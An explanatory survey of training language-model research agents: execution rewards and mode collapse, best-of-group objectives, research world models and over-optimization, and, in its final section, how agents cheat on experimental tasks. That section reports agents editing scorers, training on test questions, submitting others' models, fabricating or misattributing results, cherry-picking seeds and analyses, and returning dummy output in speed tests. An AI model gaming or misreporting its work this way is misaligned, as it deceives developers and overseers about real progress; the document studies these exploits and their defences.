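Si and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO, using the executor's measurements as the reward:

| | Mathematics | Language modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward before training | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward after training | 0.343 | 0.246 |
| Reward for matching the baseline | 0.480 | 0.307 |

The highest reward in each group went up and down without a clear upward trend.

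Both averages ended below the reward for matching the baseline, because failed ideas score 0. The averages could have risen because more ideas ran, even if the ideas were no better. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, a rise from 53% to 71% in the share that ran would explain the whole gain in mathematics, and a rise from 63% to 80% would explain it in language modelling.

The proposals also became much less varied, which is called mode collapse. On the language-modelling task, 51 of the first 128 proposals used one of two simple ideas, compared with 119 of 128 by the end. The two ideas were swapping one standard normalization step for another and averaging the model's weights over training.

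The model's reasoning also became shorter on both tasks, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's had grown longer as it trained on mathematics. During the first 20 updates, ideas that followed the longest reasoning ran less often than those that followed the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that the model learned to reason more briefly because longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas, which fail more often.

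### Average reward and best reward

Suppose a safe idea reaches an accuracy of 0.50 and its code works 95% of the time. An ambitious idea reaches 0.70, but its code works only 40% of the time. The table shows the average score of the best attempt when a researcher tries the same idea several times:

| Attempts | Safe idea | Ambitious idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.448 |
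| 3 | 0.500 | 0.549 |
| 128 | 0.500 | 0.700 |

GRPO scores attempts one at a time, so it favours the safe idea. That is the right choice for a laboratory that can run only one or two experiments. With three or more, the ambitious idea is better if only the best result counts. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) treats counting only the best result as the normal case in discovery, where raising the average without raising the maximum is no advance.

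The reward for language modelling favoured caution even more. The best idea from the search had a loss of 3.141 and would receive a reward of 0.318, only 0.011 more than the baseline. A failure receives 0, so failing lowers the reward from the baseline by about 27 times as much as the best known improvement raises it. Even an idea that good would have to run successfully at least 96% as often as one that matched the baseline to receive a higher average reward.

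Developers could improve the executor or change what training rewards. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* uses this choice as a test question and gives improving the executor as Si and colleagues' answer. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to change the training objective, which is also reasonable, and Si and colleagues discuss both options. In the example above, a better executor would be enough, because the ambitious idea gets a higher average reward once its code works 68% of the time. On the language-modelling task, the executor would have to be almost perfect unless the reward changed too.

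Collapse can happen even when no idea is riskier than another. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that in an idealised model of training, the balance between two outcomes A and B changes at this rate:

change in log(pA ÷ pB) = pA × advantage of A − pB × advantage of B

Here pA and pB are the probabilities that the policy produces each outcome. Suppose 40% of proposals use idea A, 20% use idea B and the rest fail. If A and B both earn 0.50, the average is 0.30 and both have an advantage of 0.20. The first term is 0.08 and the second is 0.04, so A gains on B although the two ideas are equally good. The drift would stop once the failures disappeared, because every advantage would then be zero, but A's lead would have grown by then.

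Sinha and colleagues correct for this by dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. A would then earn 1.25 and B 2.5. This preserved variety in a grid game, reasoning problems with several valid answers, and molecule design. To apply it to research proposals, a developer would have to decide when two proposals count as the same idea.

### Different words, same idea

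That decision may explain why one of Si and colleagues' own remedies failed. They tried three, all on the mathematics task, and stopped each run early when they saw no clear gain:

- They added a random sample of the previous group's ideas and results to the prompt. The rewards did not improve noticeably.
- They paid up to 0.3 extra for longer output. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose.
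- They penalised ideas that shared many words with the previous group's. The wording stayed varied, but the scores were not much better than in the original run.

A model can vary its wording while repeating the same idea. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose improvements to software, first by imitating successful changes in past projects and then with GRPO. A reward model predicted how much each idea would help. During GRPO, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8%, while those of variety in method worsened by 18% to 29%. On the training task, the average predicted reward and the highest among eight ideas rose. On other tasks, the average fell slightly and the highest among eight hardly changed.

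A more accurate reward model narrowed the range of proposed methods further. As its accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the most common type of method grew from 49.1% of proposals to 58.8% and then 62.5%. If one type of method usually scores higher, a more accurate reward model favours it more consistently.

Zou and colleagues therefore sort the ideas into families of methods and lower the reward for families that usually do well:

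adjusted reward = reward − β × s × φ

β sets the strength of the correction, s is the standard deviation of rewards in the group, and φ measures how far the family's usual reward is above average. The best idea in each family keeps its original reward. Suppose the correction for a popular family is 0.10 and two of its ideas earn 0.60 and 0.58. The first keeps its 0.60, but the second drops to 0.48, below the best idea from another family at 0.50. The policy can still earn a high reward with a popular method, but it gains less from near-copies.

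A test on records from the nanoGPT speedrun used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters and didn't run the proposed ideas. The most common family of methods made up 42% of proposals after imitation, 62% after GRPO and 34% with the correction. At least one of eight proposals used the right family in 78% of cases after imitation, 70% after GRPO and 91% with the correction.

Zou and colleagues ran the ideas in a commercial recommendation system. At least one of the top three ideas from their 8-billion-parameter model reduced the loss in 83% of cases with the correction and 79% without it. For the top idea alone, the figures were 69% and 68%. As expected, variety seems to help mainly when there are several attempts. But any reduction in loss counted as a success, so the test doesn't show whether the best ideas became better.

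Models can also narrow their ideas without any training. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied prompted agents that repeatedly edit a training program and keep the edits that raise a score. Over 500 rounds, the text of the edits stayed as varied as before, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, barely helped. The researchers think the model starts with a strong preference for certain edits, such as changes to the learning rate, and that keeping whatever raises the score strengthens that preference.

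Much of the improvement was also specific to the score. In one task, the agent edited a program that trains a small model to solve mathematics problems, and He and colleagues compared its gains with those on separate reasoning tests after 300 rounds:

| Method | Gain on the agent's own score, in points | Approximate gain on separate tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 11.7 | 4.4 |
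| Random edits from a fixed collection | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Agent with diversity measures | 11.5 | 8.5 |

On the separate tests, the ordinary agent did little better than random edits. The agent in the last row favours kinds of change it has recently neglected and rejects proposals that closely resemble earlier ones. Every ten rounds, it checks the separate tests and undoes recent changes if they improve only its own score.

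These checks explain only part of the advantage. Across the four tasks, the share of the gain that carried over to separate tests was 0.44 for the ordinary agent, 0.71 with the two diversity measures alone and 0.79 with the checks as well. On further tests that the agent never used, the figures were 0.74 for the full method and 0.41 for the ordinary agent. This is good evidence that variety can lead to better results, at least for prompted agents.

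### Rewarding the best of a group

A more direct remedy is to train for the best result instead of the average. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) first showed that the problem also occurs in ordinary programming. After GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 25.7% of contest problems in one attempt, up from 21.1%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, it solved 51.6%, down from 54.1%.

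Their method scores an attempt by the groups it could belong to. For groups of two, they pair an attempt with each of the others, take the higher score in each pair and add up the results. The table below applies this to the four proposals used earlier to explain GRPO, with averages in place of sums, which changes only the scale:

| Score | Ordinary advantage | Average best score in its pairs | New advantage |
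|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.533 | −0.023 |
| 0.48 | +0.08 | 0.533 | −0.023 |
| 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.540 | −0.017 |
| 0.62 | +0.22 | 0.620 | +0.063 |

The new method reinforces only the best proposal and treats a failure no worse than a result of 0.48, so ambitious ideas carry much less risk. On programming tasks, Bagirov and colleagues improved the best-of-k score by up to 3.7 percentage points over other training methods.

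Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, take this further by training a model on a single problem and keeping only the best solution it finds. Their objective is

log of the average of e^(β × reward)

A larger β gives more weight to high rewards. When β is 2, the average inside the logarithm is 2.63 for the safe idea above and 2.22 for the ambitious one, so the safe idea still scores higher. When β is 5, the averages are 11.6 and 13.8, so the ambitious idea scores higher. The researchers adjust β during training because too high a value early on makes training unstable.

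The method also starts new attempts from promising earlier solutions. To separate the two effects, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had the model write a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, that should run as fast as possible. The table gives the running time of the best kernel in microseconds:

| Training | Starting from scratch | Building on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
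| Average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Emphasis on the best reward | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The best human kernel took 1,371. When every attempt started from scratch, training made little difference, whichever reward the researchers used. When attempts could build on earlier ones, emphasising the best reward cut the time by 39% compared with training on the average. Si and colleagues' policy started from the same baseline code every time, so changing the reward alone might not have improved its best ideas. But the kernel comparison covers only one task, and the researchers say that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

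*CURIO* (2026) warns that emphasising the best reward with a large β may lead a model to neglect promising directions that score poorly at first. The paper adds a bonus for unusual choices whose effects are hard to predict. Lin and colleagues similarly add a bonus for less common mechanisms when they train a model to propose improvements to language models.

### One prompt and one model

Si and colleagues used a single prompt for each environment. Every update used the same code and problem, so the policy could keep earning rewards by repeating an idea that had worked before. With many different problems, no single idea would work on all of them, and the policy might have to learn when each idea is useful.

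*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that rewarding results produces better ideas. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to advise a coding agent, using 1,000 situations from ten Kaggle tasks. An idea earned a reward of 1 if it improved the agent's current solution and 0 if it did not or if the code failed. They tested the adviser on 51 other tasks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the coding agent and three runs per task. On a scale from 0 for the worst human competitor to 100 for the best, the average score rose from 53.2 to 58.4 and the best of three from 56.6 to 63.1.

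The adviser's ideas did not converge on one type either. Its most common type, changes to how a model trains, fell from 32.4% of ideas to 27.5%, while ideas for building better input data rose from 13.4% to 20.9%. Rewarding results can therefore improve more than just the average result on new problems. But the best of three is a much weaker test than the best of 128, and a reward that is the same for any improvement does not encourage a model to look for large ones.

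The size of the model may also matter. Si and colleagues trained only Qwen3-30B, and they suggest that a lack of variety in the original model may have contributed to the collapse. In their search, only Claude-4.5-Opus kept improving with further rounds. A stronger policy might also write more complicated ideas in a form that the executor can implement. But strength alone is unlikely to prevent narrowing, since He and colleagues observed it in the newer Claude Opus 4.7 as well as in GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B, where it was most severe.

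## Can predicted results replace costly experiments?

Rewarding measured results means running every proposal, which becomes very expensive when each experiment trains a language model. Lin and colleagues work through an example with 100 training updates. For each update, the policy receives 32 research states, each consisting of a task and a history of earlier proposals, and makes eight proposals per state:

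100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 experiments

Training a model with 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The total is therefore

25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

At $14.208 per GPU-hour, this would cost over $16 million. The example assumes large experiments. A set of 300 experiments that Lin and colleagues ran averaged about 14 GPU-hours each, and at that size the total would be about $5 million. Si and colleagues could afford execution rewards partly because each of their language-modelling experiments took only about 3.3 GPU-hours.

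Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, point out that a server can generate many proposals together and share the computing work among them, while every experiment needs its own processor and workspace. Running more experiments at once therefore doesn't reduce the resources each one uses. A model that predicted the results would need only the proposals as input.

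### Research world models

Unlike a judge trained on citations, a research world model predicts the result of an experiment, which a developer can check by running it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, express the prediction as

predicted gain = M(environment, proposed change, past records)

Here M is the world model, and the gain is the improvement over a reference version of the system. They collected records of 2,653 real experiments from nine environments. These experiments had taken 171,862 GPU-hours and covered pretraining, later training in mathematics and programming, and the speed of a finished model. For most tests the world model was Claude Opus 5, which they prompted but did not train.

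They measured how well the predicted order of the proposals matched the real order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship:

| Source of the records in the prompt | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Same environment (average of five) | 0.506 | 0.774 |
| Other environments (average of five) | 0.628 | 0.729 |

Records from other environments improved the predicted order more than the predicted gains, whose average error fell by only about 7%. The improvement also varied by environment, and in two of the five it was small enough to be due to chance.

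A change that helps one model can harm another. One proposal for NanoChat, a small language model, was a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights. Similar changes had mostly helped in other environments, so a simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments predicted a gain of 0.018. But NanoChat's reference version already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude predicted that it would be worse by 0.035, even without records of past experiments.

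Past results mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on one pretraining task, and the worst model with records of past results (0.638) did better than the best model without them (0.621). Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.892.

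Better predictions also led to better choices over eight rounds of research. In each round, the world model chose three of 16 new candidates to run, and the results were added to its records. Starting with 244 records from the same environment raised the best gain it found by 15.8%, compared with 11.6% for 244 records from other environments. The candidates came from a fixed pool of experiments with known results, so the test did not measure how well the model could invent proposals.

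Predicting the results of 16 proposals cost about $6.30, compared with about $127 for one typical experiment.

### Training on predicted gains

Lin and colleagues used such predictions as rewards in a method called LM2LM. The model being trained, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to a small language model's architecture, training objective or optimizer, while the small model's size, data and training budget stay fixed. GPT-6-sol predicts the gain, and when a proposal needs a real test, GPT-6-astra writes the code. The tasks cover four families of autoregressive language models, which predict text one token at a time, and four families of diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens step by step.

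The researchers first ran 100 experiments and put the results into GPT-6-sol's prompt. During training, they turned each prediction into a reward:

reward = predicted gain ÷ task scale, kept between −6 and 6

The task scale reflects how much the reference result varies between runs and how widely the predictions for that task spread. If the scale is 0.002, a predicted gain of 0.006 gives a reward of 3, and an implausible prediction of 0.05 gives 6 instead of 25. Dividing by the scale keeps tasks with large gains from dominating training, and limiting the reward keeps extreme predictions from dominating it.

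A high predicted gain isn't enough to make a proposal useful, so further rules apply:

| Proposal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid and new | Scaled prediction plus a diversity bonus |
| Repeats one from the history | 1 less than the lowest valid proposal in its group |
| Has no effect on the model | −3 |
| Impossible to implement | −6 |

Without the second rule, the policy could earn a high reward by copying a past success, which would teach the researchers nothing new.

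The diversity bonus depends on how many valid proposals in the group use the same kind of mechanism. If n proposals share a mechanism, each gets a rarity of 1/n. The bonus is

bonus = 0.3 × s × (rarity − average rarity) ÷ standard deviation of rarity

where s is the standard deviation of the group's scaled predictions. Suppose that five of eight proposals change the learning rate, two change normalization and one changes attention, and that s is 1. The attention proposal gains about 0.70 and the normalization proposals gain 0.14 each, while the learning-rate proposals lose 0.20 each. A common idea can still win if its predicted gain is high enough.

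Training the policy also requires histories, and real results are scarce. Lin and colleagues therefore added the policy's earlier proposals to the histories, with predicted gains in place of measured ones. All the histories in the final tests contained real results.

After updates 16, 40 and 64, the researchers paused training and ran 31, 38 and 31, respectively, of the proposals that GPT-6-sol rated highest. They added the results to GPT-6-sol's prompt without changing its weights, then continued training with its new predictions. By update 96, the method had used 200 real experiments and predicted the results of more than 24,000 proposals.

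### Results on new tasks

For the final test, Lin and colleagues used ten tasks that differed from the training tasks in model size or training budget. Each system made four proposals for each of 78 research states, and the researchers ran every proposal. The table gives the average gain and the average of the best gain in each set of four. Gains are reductions in prediction error, measured in thousandths of a bit per byte for autoregressive models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models.

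| System | Autoregressive: average | Autoregressive: best of four | Diffusion: average | Diffusion: best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 11.39 | −4.18 | 5.89 |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 1.98 | 4.43 |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 records | 6.15 | 11.27 | 4.94 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 7.10 | 9.93 |

Unlike Si and colleagues' training, this training improved the best proposals as well as the average. Best of four is an easier test than best of 128, but the policy clearly did more than avoid failures. On autoregressive models, 39.2% of its proposals made the result worse, compared with 29.6% for GPT-6-sol with records, yet its average gain was almost three times as large.

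The trained policy's lead on autoregressive models is less general than the averages suggest. Twelve of the 60 states involve the Qwen3 family and account for about four-fifths of the policy's total gain. Compared with GPT-6-sol with records, the policy had a higher average on only 51.7% of the 60 states. It lost to that system on all 17 NanoChat states, where its average proposal made the model slightly worse. NanoChat had little room for improvement, and no system gained much there. Without the Qwen3 states, the trained policy still had the highest average, 4.42 compared with 3.09 for the next best system.

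Lin and colleagues also trained a policy without any Qwen3 tasks or records and tested it on the Qwen3 family. Its average gain was 53.72, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6-sol with records from the other families. This is good evidence that the policy learned something it could apply to an unfamiliar architecture. But the test had only 12 states, and the Qwen3 tasks used the same training data and evaluation as two of the training families.

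Generating the rewards cost $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 that Lin and colleagues spent on 300 records for GPT-6-sol. Nearly all of it paid for real experiments, and the predictions cost less than $900. Updating the policy brought the total to $56,100, which is only about 6% less than the $60,000. GPT-6-sol without records needed no experiments and did about as well on autoregressive models as it did with records. The saving is much larger compared with running every proposal, which would have cost millions of dollars.

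### Over-optimization and its correction

A world model that is accurate on past experiments may become unreliable during training, because the policy learns to make proposals with high predicted gains, including ones whose gains the world model overestimates. This can lead to over-optimization, where rewards rise but real results do not improve.

To measure it, Lin and colleagues trained a second policy with a world model that kept its original 100 records throughout. At several points they ran both policies' proposals for the autoregressive test states. They then checked how often each world model correctly predicted which of two proposals would do better, where guessing would be right half the time:

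| Records | After 16 updates | After 128 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Updated with real runs | Not stated | 0.61 |

To compare fixed records with updated ones, Lin and colleagues extended training beyond 96 updates and added a fourth round of real runs. With fixed records, the predictions ended up worse than guessing, and 55% of the proposals that training reinforced were below their group's real average, up from 18% early on. With updated records, that share stayed between 30% and 36% at the points they report.

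The two policies made different proposals, so the researchers also scored one set of proposals with both sets of records. Accuracy on LM2LM's proposals after 96 updates was 0.46 with the original records and 0.61 with the updated ones, so the new records were responsible for the difference.

One NanoChat proposal shows how this happens. It changed the number of tokens the model processes before each weight update. The original records contained no example of this change, and GPT-6-sol gave it a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, but its real reward on the test states was about −1.46. At first, about 30% of both policies' NanoChat proposals during training included the change. With fixed records, the share reached 79% by update 64.

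In LM2LM, the change was common enough by update 16 that seven of the first 31 real runs included it, and five of those seven made NanoChat worse. Once GPT-6-sol had these results, it gave the change a reward of −1.66, close to the real value. The change's share peaked at 45%, then fell to 8% by update 64. By the end of training, the average result on NanoChat was −1.89, compared with −10.84 for the policy with fixed records.

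The choice of proposals to run matters because those with the highest predicted results are the most likely to be overestimated, and training reinforces them. When Lin and colleagues picked proposals at random instead, the first round missed the harmful NanoChat change. The second round, after update 40, corrected its reward, but the policy responded slowly, and the change still reached 80% of that family's training proposals at update 48. The random runs also introduced a new error. One run replaced part of the attention mechanism in an OLMo model and happened to improve the model by 1.43%. GPT-6-sol then began to favour the change, and by update 96 it appeared in 53% of the policy's OLMo test proposals, where it made the model worse on average.

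The average gain on autoregressive models was 17.06 when the researchers ran the highest-rated proposals and 10.84 when they ran random ones. But a policy trained with 200 fixed records, and no new runs during training, reached 14.76, so much of LM2LM's success comes from having enough records at the start. Oddly, random runs did worse than no new runs, which suggests that one misleading result can have a large effect.

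### Correcting the scores

Yang and colleagues correct the predicted scores themselves. They trained agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters to write programs for Kaggle competitions. An untrained copy of each agent's starting model predicted how well the programs would score, so the agents could not simply absorb a stronger model's knowledge. The researchers ran the programs for about 10% of the groups and compared the results with the predictions. They describe the error as

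predicted score = true score + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the error that would remain after averaging many predictions for the same program. If the world model overestimates every program in a group by 0.2, the group's average also rises by 0.2 and the advantages under GRPO don't change. Bias does harm when it differs between programs. Yang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, longer training doesn't reduce the limit that bias places on the final score.

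To reduce the bias, the researchers use the real results to learn a conversion from predicted to true scores. Suppose programs predicted to score 0.6 actually score 0.3 on average, and those predicted to score 0.8 average 0.7. The conversion replaces 0.6 with 0.3 and 0.8 with 0.7, which doubles the difference between the two scores. They update the conversion as new results arrive.

To reduce the effect of noise, they give more weight to groups with real results:

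weight = 1 + current prediction error ÷ prediction error after warm-up

A group with only predictions has a weight of 1. The weight of a group with real results starts at 2 and rises when the predictions become less accurate, up to a limit of 4.

The table gives average scores on two sets of competitions that were not part of training, as percentages of human competitors beaten:

| Agent and reward | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
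|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, real results | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| 4 billion, predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| 4 billion, corrected predictions | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| 9 billion parameters, real results | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| 9 billion, predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| 9 billion, corrected predictions | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training on predictions alone gave most of the benefit, since the untrained agents scored only 7.3 and 9.6 on MLE-Dojo. Adding the corrections gave the rest, using less than a third of the computing time that real results required for the 4-billion-parameter agent and a slightly smaller share for the larger one. Corrected training scored slightly higher than training on real results, but this may be partly chance, because the theory predicts only that it will approach the same optimum. Mixing real and predicted scores without the corrections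 did worse than using real results alone.

The conversion can move two predicted scores closer together or make them equal, but it can't reverse their order, so it can't place a better program above one that the world model rated higher. Yang and colleagues' proof assumes that the bias never reverses the true order. The NanoChat change broke that assumption, because GPT-6-sol overestimated one kind of proposal and not others. A record in the prompt can correct the predictions for that kind alone.

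Giving real results more weight offers some protection when the order is wrong, but this protection is limited because the weight is capped at 4. If one group in eight has real results, it can have at most 4/11 of the total weight, so the predictions still supply most of the training signal.

### Predicting less, or running a little

Choosing between proposals may not require predicting their results. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* that a prediction computed from a program and its task description adds no evidence to what they already contain. They prove that a system that predicts the run before choosing can't do better than the best possible system that chooses directly from the same information. The proof concerns ideal systems, so it doesn't show which approach works better for real models.

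A model with 9 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results, picked the better program in 79.4% of new pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general language models. When neither program had appeared in training, it was right 71.5% of the time, though the tasks were familiar.

Lee and colleagues used the model to guide search by prompted agents, not to train a policy. It made three agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster, with similar or better scores. When they substituted a judge that was right only 56% of the time, all three agents scored lower than they had originally. Replacing real runs with slightly informative predictions can therefore make results worse than using no predictions.

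A direct comparison also has a weakness as a reward, because it ignores the size of the difference. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one program always scores 0.60, while another scores 0.61 51% of the time and 0 otherwise. The second wins more often, but its average score is about 0.31.

Small experiments can improve on prediction alone. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, found language models unreliable at forecasting exact results, so they had a prompted model rank 15 candidate programs and ran only the top-ranked one. This raised an agent's average score on 20 machine-learning tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. Letting the model run quick pilot experiments before choosing raised it to 0.729. Running every candidate in full, without counting the extra time, gave 0.748. Ranking alone achieved about 40% of the gain from running every candidate, and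 adding pilot experiments achieved about 70%.

Another option is to run a program only when its predicted result needs checking. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 497,000 logged runs to predict a program's output, including error messages and scores. Their search agent ran a program if the model's confidence was low or if the predicted score would be a new best. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40% with little change in the results. The second rule, like LM2LM's real runs, checks the predictions that would do the most damage if they were too high.

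### New kinds of proposals and larger models

Predictions are weakest on unfamiliar work, where researchers would most want them. Ko and colleagues' model correctly predicted 77.9% of outputs for new programs on familiar tasks, but 53.3% on three tasks left out of its training. Lin and colleagues' policy could combine mechanisms from a library and suggest new variants of them, so GPT-6-sol mostly judged familiar kinds of changes. Nobody has shown that a research world model can recognise a good idea of an entirely new kind.

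The evidence also comes from small models. The largest model in Lin and colleagues' final tests had 486 million parameters and appeared in only two of the 78 states. On those two, the trained policy's average was slightly below that of GPT-6-sol with records. Wang and colleagues tested transfer between environments only for autoregressive pretraining, with models of similar size. The method would save the most money on much larger models, but a developer could not afford 200 real runs of those. The records would therefore have to come from smaller models, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

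Both studies differ from a full research campaign because every experiment starts from the same reference version. In a campaign, a successful change becomes part of the next baseline, and two changes that help separately may not help together. Lin and colleagues test single proposals and leave longer campaigns, as well as the later stages of training a language model, to future work.

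## How agents cheat on experimental tasks, and what prevents it

A reward based on running an experiment is more reliable than one based on predicting its result, but only if the agent can't raise the score without doing the research. Agents have raised scores by corrupting the data, the scoring program, the reported result, or the statistics that separate a real effect from luck. A defence against one of these often doesn't prevent the others.

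### What agents corrupt

The most direct way to cheat is to change the scorer. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) describes an early trial in which OpenAI's Codex agent edited the evaluation software to inflate its score. An agent whose score depends on speed could alter the clock that times its program.

An agent can also cheat by using data that should be off limits, without tampering with the scorer. In the same benchmark, MiniMax M2.5 had to improve a small model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It loaded all 448 test questions as training data and repeated them ten times. Sometimes the agent can read the answers directly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes research in which a user kept pressing an agent to raise its score on a file of labelled examples. Agents that took shortcuts mostly copied the labels into their predictions or trained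 on them.

If the reward depends on what the agent reports, the agent can falsify the report. *MLR-Bench* (2025) found that a prompted coding agent generated simulated results when its experiments failed to run, even when explicitly told not to fabricate any.

Agents may invent numbers less often than they attach real ones to the wrong experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 135 papers that nine prompted agents had written on open research problems. Only 21 had passed an integrity check by a language model. The study traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A simple check that a number appears somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

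Reported results can mislead even when every number is real and correctly labelled. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study called InnovationEval, in which agents made many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection.

### The best of 50 seeds

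A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Suppose a method reaches 70% accuracy on average, and its results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. A single run has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding 72%. If an agent tries 50 seeds, the chance that at least one run exceeds 72% is

1 − 0.9772^50 ≈ 0.68

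The average score of the best run also follows from the normal distribution. Let φ(x) be the probability density of a run that lands x points above average, and Φ(x) the probability that a run lands below x. The other 49 runs must all land below the best one, and any of the 50 could be the best, so

average gain = 50 × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^49 dx ≈ 2.25 points

An agent that reports its best seed will therefore claim about 72.25% on average, although it has improved nothing.

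| Seeds tried | Average gain from luck, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 200 | 2.75 |

The agent could report the average of all 50 runs instead of the best one. The average has a standard error of only 1/√50, or 0.14 points. The designer could also rerun the chosen method with new seeds. Testing the winning model on new data is a weaker check, because it removes only the variation that comes from which examples the test happens to contain. The rest comes from real differences between the trained models, so the luckiest model may be better than the others even though its method is no better than before.

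Agents can select an analysis in the same way. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four prompted frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. A valid test would produce a significant result 5% of the time, but the agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also used the data to choose which tests to count.

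Their remedy takes advantage of the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can repeat the same work from the beginning. They rerun it on random subsamples of the data and measure how often it chooses the same analysis. The ratio λ compares how often it does so when the analysis looks at least as favourable as the original with how often it does so overall. By Bayes' rule,

corrected p-value = λ × reported p-value

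If λ is 2, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. The correction requires many extra runs of the agent, which is practical for a short data analysis but not for experiments that each take days.

### Exploits that need no tampering

Some exploits leave the scorer, the data and the report intact. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of cheating found in records of AI research agents. In one case, the agent knew that the test set had equal numbers of each class and forced its predictions to match. This can correct some wrong answers without making the model any better at telling the classes apart. In another, the task was to make a language model generate text faster, and the agent's system returned dummy text during the speed test.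 This raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

METR ran into a similar problem on the nanoGPT speedrun. According to Li and colleagues, agents froze the small model's weights or stopped training as soon as it reached the target loss. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to tell such brittle gains from legitimate improvements.

*BenchShield* (2026), which describes software for monitoring agents during tests, states that an agent can stay within every boundary the designer has declared and still exploit a weak criterion for success. Locking files wouldn't prevent dummy text from scoring well. The designer would also have to check the quality of the text during the speed test, and think to do so before the agent found the gap.

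### How often agents cheat

According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR reported in June 2025 that models cheated at unusually high rates on RE-Bench, its set of seven open-ended AI research-engineering tasks. Some models altered the evaluation software while it was running. METR also found that instructions could reduce cheating, but only in narrow settings. Later benchmarks measured the problem more systematically, again with prompted agents.

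PostTrainBench gives an agent a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on a particular test. It gets internet access but no starter code or training data. Rank and colleagues used four base models with up to 4 billion parameters and seven tests, on subjects including mathematics, programming and medical advice. The rules forbid training on test questions or submitting a different model. Another language model reviews each run, and any run it flags receives the base model's score.

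The reviewer found 23 cases of contamination or forbidden model use across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for none. Some agents loaded the test questions directly, while others wrote "synthetic" examples that copied them. In one run, Opus 4.6 renamed the functions in copied programming problems but changed nothing else. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training after repeated failures and submitted a finished model that someone else had trained.

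Some violations may not have been deliberate. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the evaluation data of BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, but the public copy labels that data "train". In another run, the same agent noted that the rules barred it from using OpenAI's models to generate training data. It used them anyway more than four hours later, perhaps because the rule had dropped out of its context.

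Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the most flags. The evidence is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score (21.6%, compared with 23.2% for Opus 4.6) and no flags.

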